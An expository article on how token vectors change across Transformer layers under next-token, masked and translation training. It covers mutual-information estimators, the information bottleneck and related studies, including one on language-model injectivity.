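# How token representations change across Transformer layers under left-to-right, masked and translation training

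## The three training objectives and the experiment that compared them

A Transformer is a neural network that turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector at every layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation, or hidden state. How the vector changes from layer to layer depends on what the network is trained to predict. Researchers commonly train Transformers to predict the next token of a text, to recover tokens that have been hidden from a text, or to translate. Today's chat systems are based on next-token prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as standard for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its later models.

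Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) made the most direct comparison of the three objectives in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained the same six-layer network on the same text with each objective and followed the tokens' vectors from the bottom layer to the top.

### How a layer rewrites a vector

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system. In its base model, every token's vector has 512 numbers. The starting vector is the sum of one part that depends only on token identity (which vocabulary item the token is) and another that depends only on the token's position. The word *dog* in second place therefore starts with the same vector in every sentence, and any information about the surrounding words has to be added later.

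A token's vector takes in information from other tokens through attention. At each layer, the network computes a score between a token and every token it may attend to, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens according to the weights. The base model does this eight times in parallel, with different learned parameters each time. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. Any limit on attention therefore limits what a token's vector can contain.

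Both steps add their result to the old vector instead of replacing it. This is the residual connection, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes it in simplified form as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward network adds. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that Vaswani and colleagues apply after each addition.) Because of the sum, a vector carries its old content upward by default. If token identity becomes hard to read off a vector at a high layer, the additions along the way must have cancelled it or drowned it out.

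### One sentence under three objectives

The example covers only the second position in the sentence *my dog is hairy*, with each word treated as one token. The black square stands for a special mask symbol.

| Objective | Input | What the second vector can draw on | What the network must predict from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | my dog is hairy | *my*, *dog* | *is* |
| Masked | my ■ is hairy | *my*, ■, *is*, *hairy* | *dog* |
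| Translation | my dog is hairy | all four words | nothing directly; a decoder uses all four vectors to write *mein Hund ist haarig* |

A left-to-right model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. During training the whole sentence is present, so the network has to block attention to later tokens, or the answer would be there to copy. Vaswani and colleagues do this in their decoder by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. One pass over the sentence then yields a prediction at every position: *dog* from *my*, *is* from *dog*, *hairy* from *is*. Training minimises the sum of these errors,

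$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

A masked model uses the text on both sides of a token, so the token to be predicted has to be hidden in the input. The usual method, from *BERT* by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), selects 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with the mask symbol and 10% with a random vocabulary item, and leaves 10% unchanged. A random replacement could turn their example sentence *my dog is hairy* into *my apple is hairy*. In a text of 1,000 tokens, about 120 are masked, 15 are swapped and 15 are left alone. The model must predict the original token in all 150 cases, and the other 850 positions do not count towards the error.

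Training includes swapped and unchanged tokens because the mask symbol never occurs in the ordinary text the model is later used on. With this mixture, an ordinary-looking word may be the original or a replacement, and the model may have to predict it, so it has to form a usable representation of every token in its context. The effect on the vectors is small. When Devlin and colleagues used the mask symbol every time and then trained a name-finding system on the frozen vectors, it scored 94.0, compared with 94.9 for the mixture.

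The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of masking in which everything to the right is hidden. This fairly describes the available context, but the two objectives also differ in what the layers must produce. The final vector at each position must predict the token at that position in a masked model, but the next token in a left-to-right model, where the input token is only a clue.

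In translation, an encoder reads the English source sentence with attention running in both directions. A decoder then writes the German translation one token at a time, attending to the encoder's top-layer vectors. Only the German words count towards the error. Voita and colleagues analysed the encoder because it reads the same English text as the other two models.

### The two jobs of a token's vector

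Voita and colleagues point out that a token's vector in a language model must both lead to the right prediction at its own position and supply information that the network uses to build the vectors of other tokens. In a left-to-right model, for example, the vector at *dog* has to make *is* likely. It also has to make the subject of the sentence available to the vector at *is*, from which the model will predict *hairy*.

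In a translation model, the decoder can draw on all the encoder's vectors at every step, and no encoder vector predicts a label itself. The vector at *dog* is useful as long as the decoder can extract information from it that helps it write *Hund* or choose *mein* over *meine*.

Voita and colleagues connect the two jobs with the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps what predicts the output and drops the rest of the input. Once a layer drops information from the representation of the whole sentence, later layers cannot recover it. A single token's vector, however, can regain lost information from the other tokens through attention.

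In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how far the two jobs compete in left-to-right models. They cut the training signal that normally runs from the error at a later token back into the vectors of earlier tokens. The resulting "myopic" model can still attend to earlier vectors, but training no longer shapes those vectors for later use. With the architecture of the small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), the myopic version had a prediction error of 3.40, against 3.28 for ordinary training. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all had an error of 5.33. Most of what later tokens gain from earlier ones therefore seems to be a by-product of ordinary next-token prediction.

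The result has limits. Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which each answer was a sum of sines of ten earlier numbers, so computing each sine in advance was useful. The ordinary model did prepare for later positions on this task, and the myopic one did no better than a model that always answers zero. In real text, advance preparation mattered more as models grew, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The networks of the 2019 study are smaller than the small GPT-2, which suggests that competition between the two jobs was mild in its left-to-right model. This may not hold for current large models, which would need to be tested separately.

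### Two puzzles from earlier work

Before 2019, researchers mostly studied a model's token vectors with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from them. Two of the results were hard to explain.

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, probed four-layer LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word. For each word, the probe had to name its part of speech and the types of phrase that contain it, at one, two and three levels up the grammatical tree. For the highest of these labels the two objectives went different ways:

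| Accuracy on the label three levels up | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 47.0% | 64.2% | 63.0% | 59.7% |
| Translation encoder | 56.3% | 59.1% | 63.0% | 67.5% |

Blevins and colleagues guessed that the language model lost some of the grammatical information it had built up because information specific to its task, such as word probabilities, took its place. The translation encoder kept improving up to its top layer only for the labels two and three levels above the word, though Voita and colleagues' summary omits this limit. The encoder's first layer was best for part of speech, and its third was slightly ahead for the phrase directly above the word. The training objective is only one possible explanation for the contrast between the two networks, because they also differed in training data and size, and the language model joined a forward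 and a backward network that had been trained separately.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made this same complaint about the data and held its genre and quantity constant. They also used a probe to identify, from one word's vector, another word a fixed distance away, such as two places earlier. Puzzlingly, the probe did better with vectors from untrained LSTMs, whose weights were random, than with those from any trained network.

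Zhang and Bowman had run the test to explain why their random networks also did well on CCG supertags, labels from combinatory categorial grammar that say what a word combines with on its left and right. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, a random network reached 85.4% and the best trained network 93.1%. When they cut the probe's data to 1%, the random networks fell to about 61% and the best trained network only to 83.9%. The likely reason is that a random network passes the neighbouring words along nearly intact, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which label, so a high score may owe as much to the probe as to the network.

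Voita and colleagues offered one explanation for both puzzles. Training makes a network discard information that its objective does not need, and an untrained network has not gone through this process. In their account, a language model loses grammatical detail near the top because its top layers have to produce a prediction. The argument is plausible, but it fits Zhang and Bowman's result only loosely. Zhang and Bowman tested for information about neighbouring words, while Voita and colleagues relate that test mainly to their own results on how well a vector preserves the identity of its own token.

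### What the 2019 study held fixed

To avoid the mismatches in earlier work, the study changed the training objective and kept nearly everything else the same. All three models use the Transformer base settings, with six layers, vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads. For the two language models, Voita and colleagues used only the encoder stack. The training text came from the WMT shared task, a yearly translation competition, with 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs in one series of experiments and 40.8 million English-French pairs in another. They trained the language models on the English side only. All models shared one English vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and started from the same initial weights.

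They repeated the experiments with other random starting weights and with smaller data sets, down to 2.5 million sentence pairs. They trained on 38 million of the French sentence pairs and held out the other 2.8 million, using the English side of those for the analysis. They report that the findings held for both language pairs, all data sizes and all starting weights, although the published graphs show only the English-German models trained on the full data set. Their measurements relied less on probes than on mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), canonical correlation (which compares two sets of vectors) and checks of which vectors lie close together.

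As vectors move up through the layers of the left-to-right model, they lose information about the current token and its past and gain information about the next token. The masked model's vectors first take in context and lose some information about the token's identity, which the top layers then rebuild. In the translation encoder, context refines the vectors, but they change less than in the other two models and keep most of the information about the token's identity.

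### What it did not hold fixed

The left-to-right model has a different training target from the other two, and it also can't attend to tokens on the right. When its vectors differ from the masked model's, the cause may be next-token prediction, the missing right-hand context, or both. The masked model and the translation encoder attend in both directions, so missing right-hand context can't explain differences between those two.

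Zhang and Bowman's results suggest how much the missing right-hand context can matter. With 5 million training sentences, their forward-only language model reached 84.0% accuracy on CCG supertags, a forward and a backward model combined reached 92.6%, and the translation encoder reached 92.2%. Adding the backward direction raised accuracy by more than eight points, while the two-directional language model and the translation encoder, which have different objectives, differed by less than half a point. These models are LSTMs, and the test is hard for any forward-only model because a supertag partly describes what stands to the right of a word. Even so, the results are a reason not to credit every difference to the objective.

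In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) separated the training objective from the direction of attention by training a masked model whose attention runs in one direction only. They moved the hidden tokens to the end of the document, together with markers of their original positions. A hidden token could then use the text from both sides of its original position, while an ordinary token could still use only what came before it. At 355 million parameters, this model recovered 73.4% of hidden words, against 75.1% for a masked model with attention in both directions. The direction of attention therefore affects prediction accuracy even when the masked objective stays the same. Artetxe and colleagues scored predictions but did not trace the vectors through the layers, so their experiment does not show which of the 2019 patterns would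 remain under the same control.

Later comparisons have mostly still changed the training objective and the direction of attention together. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) matched data, model size and number of training steps far more strictly than anyone had in 2019, using models of up to a billion parameters. But they still trained their next-token models with one-directional attention and their masked models with two-directional attention.

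The models also had different stopping rules. Voita and colleagues trained the masked model for 1 million steps, following Devlin and colleagues, but trained the other two to convergence, the point where further training brings no real improvement, and give no step count for them. One reason to treat the masked model differently is that it gets an error signal from only 15% of its tokens, so a million masked steps contain about as many predictions as 150,000 left-to-right steps on batches of the same size. But the masked model's weights were still updated a million times, and the stopping point can change a comparison of this kind. In the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, next-token models were ahead on text classification and question answering for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps, and then the masked models overtook them.

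## Measuring how much of a word a vector keeps

Voita and colleagues used mutual information (MI) to measure how much information about a token remains in its vector at each layer. MI is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable $X$, in bits, is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The entropy of $X$ is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that a good questioner needs, on average, to find the value of $X$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a token drawn from 1,000 equally likely words has 9.97 bits. Real words are not equally likely, which makes guessing easier. In ordinary text, the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/r$. With these frequencies, the same 1,000 words have an entropy of about 7.5 bits.

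Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about $X$ once another variable $Z$ is known:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\log_2\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}.$$

Here $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains when $Z$ is known. MI is zero if $X$ and $Z$ are independent, and it equals the entropy of $X$ if $Z$ determines $X$. The MI between a token's identity and its vector therefore lies between zero and the entropy of the token's identity.

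MI depends only on which values of $Z$ occur with which values of $X$, not on where the values of $Z$ lie in space. A layer could rotate its vectors, stretch them or apply any other reversible change, and their true MI with the token would stay the same. Practical estimates of MI can change, because they have to group nearby vectors.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used MI to define a good summary of a signal. A transcript of speech has far less entropy than the sound wave, but it keeps all the words. Whether it is a good summary depends on the purpose: it serves someone who wants the words and fails someone who wants to identify the speaker. The definition therefore needs a second variable $Y$, which stands for what the summary should help to predict. The best summary $Z$ of a signal $X$ is the one that minimises

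$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term penalizes keeping information about the input, the second rewards keeping information about the output, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. At $\beta = 0$ the best solution maps all inputs to the same point, and as $\beta$ grows it keeps finer detail.

Suppose $X$ is one of four equally likely words (*dog*, *cat*, *eat* and *sing*) and $Y$ records only whether the word is a noun or a verb.

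| Summary | Information about $X$ | Information about $Y$ | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four words apart | 2 bits | 1 bit | $2 - \beta$ |
| Keeps only noun or verb | 1 bit | 1 bit | $1 - \beta$ |
| Merges everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Keeping only the noun-verb distinction is always better than keeping all four words apart, and it is better than merging them all when $\beta$ is greater than 1. If $Y$ were the word itself, the bit that separates *dog* from *cat* would be worth keeping too. This is why Voita and colleagues expected the training objective to shape the layers. Each objective uses the same $X$ but a different $Y$, and $Y$ determines which parts of $X$ matter.

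Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to the layers of a network. Each layer computes its output from the layer below and nothing else. The layers therefore form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;h_1) \ge I(Y;h_2) \ge \ldots \ge I(Y;\hat{Y}),$$

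where $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ are the layers and $\hat{Y}$ is the network's prediction. Information about the output that one layer loses is out of reach for every layer above it. In an efficient network, Tishby and Zaslavsky argued, each layer should keep as much information about $Y$ as it can while carrying over as little as possible from the layer below. Successive layers would then move towards the bottleneck optimum.

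Their paper is theoretical and describes this path for a hypothetical network. Tishby and Zaslavsky expected the layers of a trained network to move toward the optimum, but saw no reason to think that existing training methods would reach it. They had classification in mind, where a large input such as an image leads to one of a few labels. Voita and colleagues applied this view to a harder case, in which the output is a word from a vocabulary of thousands and they studied one token's vector instead of a whole layer.

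### Why binning fails at 512 dimensions

Calculating MI requires the probabilities of categories, but a vector of 512 real numbers almost never occurs twice. If every distinct vector were its own category, each category would contain one occurrence of one word. The category would then determine the word, and the estimate would be at its maximum at every layer, whatever the network did. The estimate can vary only if some vectors share a category.

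Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), grouped vectors by binning. They divided the range of each neuron's output, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval the output fell in. Two inputs belonged to the same group if they produced the same interval for every neuron in the layer. This was practical because their networks had at most 12 neurons in a layer and only 4,096 possible inputs.

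Dividing the range of each of 512 neurons into 30 intervals gives $30^{512}$ possible categories, or about $10^{756}$. Hardly any two of a few million vectors would share a category. Coarser intervals may not help. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes an experiment by Goldfeld and colleagues on an image-recognition network in which even two intervals per neuron gave almost every input its own category.

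### The clustering estimator

Voita and colleagues clustered whole vectors instead of dividing each dimension into intervals, a method they adapted from Sajjadi and colleagues' work on image generators. They took the 1,000 most frequent tokens and collected the vectors of 5 million occurrences at each layer of each model. They then grouped these vectors into 10,000 clusters with mini-batch k-means. K-means places centres among the vectors, then repeatedly assigns vectors to their nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors. The mini-batch version uses a small random sample at each step, which makes it practical for millions of vectors.

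After clustering, the number of the cluster stands in for the vector, and MI becomes a matter of counting:

$$\hat{I}(W;C) = \sum_{w,c} \hat{p}(w,c)\log_2\frac{\hat{p}(w,c)}{\hat{p}(w)\,\hat{p}(c)},$$

where $\hat{p}(w,c)$ is the share of all occurrences that are word $w$ in cluster $c$.

Take two equally likely words, *dog* and *cat*, and two clusters. If 90% of each word's vectors fall in that word's own cluster, the shares are:

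| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| *cat* | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each word and each cluster accounts for half of the occurrences, so independence would put 0.25 in every cell. The estimate is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.76 - 0.23 = 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

If only 70% of the vectors fall in their word's cluster, the same calculation gives 0.12 bits. At 50% it gives zero. When the share drops from 90% to 70%, the accuracy of guessing the word from the cluster drops by the same amount, but MI falls by more than three quarters. An MI curve can therefore fall steeply when the clusters have mixed only moderately.

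With ten times as many clusters as words, one word can fill several clusters, for instance one for each of its typical contexts. This doesn't lower the MI estimate as long as each cluster contains only that word. The estimate falls when clusters mix different words, which is unavoidable if there are too few clusters. If there are as many clusters as vectors, the estimate returns to its maximum and is useless.

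Voita and colleagues used this estimator in two ways. First, they compared the clusters with the input token at the same position, giving the masked model ordinary text with nothing hidden. The token that the masked model would predict is then the same as the input token, so this measurement cannot separate what the vector has kept from what the model has predicted. Second, they compared the clusters with both the input token and the token to be predicted, requiring both to be among the 1,000 most frequent. For the masked model, they used only positions where a random word had replaced the original, so that the two tokens differed.

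The estimates cover only common words and leave out the other 31,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. They also depend on the distance between vectors. A cluster can mix two words whose vectors still differ in a small but reliable way, so a lower estimate does not prove that the vectors have lost the information.

As a check, Voita and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour test, which needs no clusters. They chose 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent. For each word, they collected 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of words the model might confuse with it, such as *are*, *was* and *were* for *is*. They then measured what share of the vectors closest to an occurrence of the chosen word belonged to the same word. This share would be about 10% if a layer had mixed the words completely. The curves over the layers looked very similar to the MI curves. The patterns are therefore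 unlikely to come from the choice of 10,000 clusters or from the 1,000 words, although both methods rely on which vectors lie close together.

### How a token's vector can regain information

The data-processing inequality seems to rule out a curve that falls and then rises again. For whole layers it does. Write $H^l$ for all the vectors of a sentence at layer $l$, and $x_i$ for the identity of token $i$. Then

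$$I(x_i; H^{l+1}) \le I(x_i; H^l).$$

But a single token's vector $h_i^l$ also takes in information from other tokens through attention, so for one token the inequality gives only

$$I(x_i; h_i^{l+1}) \le I(x_i; H^l).$$

The limit is what the vectors of the whole sentence contain together, which can be much more than $h_i^l$ contains alone.

A hypothetical two-word sentence starts with *dog* or *cat*, with equal probability, and always ends with *sleeps*. One layer copies the first word's identity into the vector at *sleeps* and erases it from the vector at the first position. The next layer copies it back. The mutual information between the first word and its own vector goes from 1 bit to 0 and back to 1, while the two vectors together hold 1 bit about the first word throughout.

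Information about a token can also return without a copy, because the surrounding words make some tokens more likely than others. In *my ■ is hairy*, the visible words make *dog* more likely than *table*, even though no vector starts out with the identity of *dog*. When nothing is masked, a model with attention in both directions can use both copies and context.

The left-to-right model has fewer ways to regain what it loses. Earlier tokens never attend to *dog*, so their vectors contain no copy of it, only whatever the earlier words suggest about it. Once the earlier words are fixed, the vector at *dog* depends on nothing but the vector at *dog* one layer below, and the chain argument applies again:

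$$I(x_i; h_i^{l+1} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}) \le I(x_i; h_i^l \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

If a left-to-right model drops a token's identity from its vector, later layers can recover only what can be inferred from the words before it. This restriction comes from the direction of attention and would hold for any training target. A difference between the models' curves could therefore come from the missing right-hand context rather than from next-token prediction.

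These inequalities hold for true MI, but Geiger points out that estimates may not satisfy them, because the grouping can change from layer to layer. An estimate would be expected to rise if attention had brought information back, but it can also rise only because vectors of the same word move closer together.

### A soft estimator for large models

Clustering takes a lot of computation in today's models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OLMo2, a family of left-to-right language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The version with 32 billion parameters has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. For 150 saved copies, k-means would have to run 9,600 times, once for each layer of each copy, and the model would have to process the text again to assign the vectors to the finished clusters.

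Conklin and colleagues instead used an estimator that Conklin had introduced in the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It replaces the clusters with random reference points:

1. Scale every vector to length one, so that it lies on a sphere.
2. Draw 100 points at random from the surface of the sphere.
3. Compute the cosine between the vector and each point, a measure of how closely their directions agree.
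4. Turn the cosines into 100 weights that add up to one, with larger weights for closer points.
5. Average the weights over all tokens and take the entropy of the result.

For a scaled vector $\bar{z}$ and reference points $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, the weight of point $j$ is

$$q_j(\bar{z}) = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}\cdot w_j/\varepsilon)}{\sum_k \exp(\bar{z}\cdot w_k/\varepsilon)}.$$

The temperature $\varepsilon$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the closest points. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so all the cosines are close to zero and the weights would be almost equal. Conklin and colleagues therefore lower the temperature as the dimension $d$ grows, to roughly $1/\sqrt{2d\ln n}$. For 5,120 dimensions and 100 points, this is about 0.005.

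The entropy is high when the vectors point in all directions equally, because the average weights are then nearly uniform, and low when the vectors cluster in a few directions. To obtain MI with the token, Conklin and colleagues compute the entropy separately for the occurrences of each token, average these entropies weighted by how often each token occurs, and subtract the average from the entropy for all tokens. They divide the entropies by $\log n$, so the results run from 0 to 1 and are not in bits.

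The two estimators can give the same number for different reasons. With two reference points, suppose that every vector of *dog* has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and every vector of *cat* has 0.1 and 0.9. The overall average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each word alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. MI is 0.53 bits, as in the clustering example, but here no vector of *dog* lies among the vectors of *cat*. MI is 0.47 bits short of 1 bit only because the weights are soft. Values from this estimator can be used to compare models measured in the same way, but they can't be compared with the 2019 curves.

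In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin tested the soft estimator on samples from 1,000 random normal distributions, whose entropy can be calculated exactly. Binning tended to underestimate the entropy and k-means to overestimate it, with the soft estimator in between. The soft estimator was slightly less accurate than k-means in higher dimensions, but more accurate than both alternatives when only 100 samples were available. The tests covered at most 256 dimensions, and each used a single normal distribution, which is simpler than the clustered vectors of a real model. The estimator also ignores vector length, so it misses any information stored there.

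### What the soft estimator shows about training

Conklin and colleagues measured a vector's MI with the input, which they call complexity, and its MI with the output, which they call expressivity. In the simplest version, the input is the current token and the output is the next one. They also tested wider versions with up to four tokens on each side, because training also shapes a token's vector to help with later predictions. They ran each saved copy of a model on 10,000 samples of web text.

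Training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model went through two phases. In the first, information about the output rose. In the second, as the prediction error began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. For contexts of three or four tokens, both fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because long stretches of text before and after a given point are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

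The 32-billion-parameter version followed the same course. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then wavered and slowly moved away from the optimum. The amount of training also seems to matter. In Pythia, another family of open models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters went through both phases, while one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. The Pythia models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, against 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model, which suggests that the larger Pythia model had not trained long enough to reach the second phase.

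Conklin and colleagues also plotted 75 fully trained open-weight models on the same two axes. The models fell close to the line where complexity equals expressivity, meaning that every bit kept about the input is also about the output. They treat this line as the information bottleneck optimum, but acknowledge that this is a simplification, because calculating the true optimum for a large vocabulary is not feasible. The true optimum can require more information about the input than the line allows, so a model can fall short of the line and still be as compressed as its data permit.

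Across 47 models, those closer to the line tended to score higher on six benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Lower complexity also went with higher scores (−0.38), but expressivity alone did not predict them (0.08). The relation did not hold for one benchmark, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as those on format and word count. The models also differ in size, data and later training, so these correlations do not show that compression itself improves performance.

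Conklin and colleagues track changes over training, whereas the 2019 curves of Voita and colleagues run from the bottom to the top layer of a finished network. Conklin and colleagues average their estimates over all layers, which removes the pattern that Voita and colleagues were looking for. For example, two hypothetical six-layer models could have token-identity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both average 0.6, although the first loses token identity at every layer and the second recovers it in the top layers. A fall in the average late in training therefore does not show that token identity declines towards the top layer. The estimator produces an entropy for every layer before averaging, so it could supply layer curves, but Conklin and colleagues chose the average to make models of different depths comparable.

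Conklin's thesis uses the averaged measure to compare two objectives, following five training runs of BERT, a masked model, and five of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In both models, the vectors first came to separate different tokens, then took in more context over a long phase. Late in training, the overall entropy of Pythia's vectors fell clearly, while BERT's did not show this trend. Conklin names the training objective as a possible cause, along with differences in architecture and the possibility that BERT had not trained long enough. The two models also had different training data, so this comparison isolates the objective less well than the 2019 study did.

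Yang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models*, estimated mutual information (MI) layer by layer in a large model. Between layers 12 and 28, the vectors' MI with the bottom layer fell, while their MI with the correct emotion label for a dialogue rose. Before measuring, however, they projected the vectors onto directions that represent emotions such as *joyful*, which leaves out most of what distinguishes one word from another. Their results therefore show how information about emotion changes, and information about token identity could change differently across the same layers.

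## What a falling estimate does and does not show

The estimated MI between a token and its vector can fall from one layer to the next even when the network has deleted no information about the token. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that in a large class of networks the true MI stays constant, and the estimate falls because vectors draw closer together.

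### Why the true value stays constant

A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same vectors. If different inputs also produce different vectors at a layer, those vectors determine the input, and the MI between input and layer equals the entropy of the input. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that this holds for almost any weights if the input is discrete and the activation function (the function a neuron applies to its weighted sum) is strictly increasing. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the true MI is infinite for continuous inputs. In both cases, the true MI is the same at every such layer and can't show how the layers differ.

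A single neuron is enough to see why a narrow layer need not lose anything. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the neuron compute $0.70a + 0.31b$. Its output is 0, 0.31, 0.70 or 1.01, so one number determines both inputs and carries 2 bits. Only special weights, such as two equal ones, make outputs coincide. If training changes the weights to 0.80 and 0.10, the outputs become 0, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90, and the true MI is still 2 bits. An estimate from bins depends on their width:

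| Bin width | Weights 0.70 and 0.31 | Weights 0.80 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.05 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With wide bins, half a bit of information appears to be lost during training because 0.80 and 0.90 end up in the same bin. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same effect in the small network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had studied. Its 4,096 equally likely inputs have an entropy of 12 bits. With large bins, the estimate rose and fell during training, but as the bins shrank, the curves converged to 12 bits. The estimator of Voita and colleagues depends similarly on the number of clusters.

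### What the estimates were tracking

Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to the output of every hidden neuron to study a network in which information can disappear. With noise, the same input can produce a range of slightly different vectors, and inputs whose ranges overlap become hard to tell apart. Small amounts of noise barely affected performance. A network that reads handwritten digits made 50 errors on average both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but it made about 2,200 when the noise was ten times stronger.

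Goldfeld and colleagues trained a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. The MI between the input and the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the vectors spread out. Around epoch 80, vectors of inputs from the same class began to cluster, and the MI fell. The researchers then retrained the network with a constraint on its weights that kept most neurons away from their extreme values. Tight clusters no longer formed, and apart from small early movements, the MI did not fall. The constrained network classified 98% of test cases correctly, compared with 97% for the unconstrained one, so the fall was not necessary for high accuracy.

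The binned estimates followed the same course as the true MI of the noisy networks. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had measured clustering. The curves are therefore informative about how a network arranges its vectors, but they do not measure lost information.

Their argument assumes that a neuron's output has unlimited digits, but computers round. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, accounted for rounding by training small networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, which let them calculate the MI exactly. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function, the last hidden layer lost information about the input during training. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, no hidden layer did. Networks with many neurons per layer lost nothing even at low precision. The vectors in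 the 2019 Transformers have 512 numbers each, so rounding probably doesn't explain their falling curves.

### Different prompts, different vectors

Goldfeld and colleagues reasoned about all the neurons of a layer together. Voita and colleagues measured one token's vector, and nothing so far rules out that *dog* in one sentence and *cat* in another end up with exactly the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, ruled this out for decoder-only Transformers, the standard form of left-to-right model. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final vector of the last token in a prompt $s$, given the weights $\theta$. After any fixed number $T$ of training steps,

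$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

with probability one over the random starting weights, for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and let $D(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their final vectors. Every part of the network is a smooth function of the weights, in the strong sense that a power series describes it near every point. $D$ is therefore smooth in the same sense.
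2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
3. $D$ is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's starting vector straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token into the last position.
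4. Random starting weights land on a set without volume with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this is true of all pairs at once.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but except at special points it cannot flatten a region that has volume. Training therefore has probability zero of moving the weights onto the set where two prompts collide.

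Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They ran 100,000 prompts through six language models and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs of prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model. No two vectors were within 0.000001 of each other, the threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. The closest pairs they examined in this model were pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

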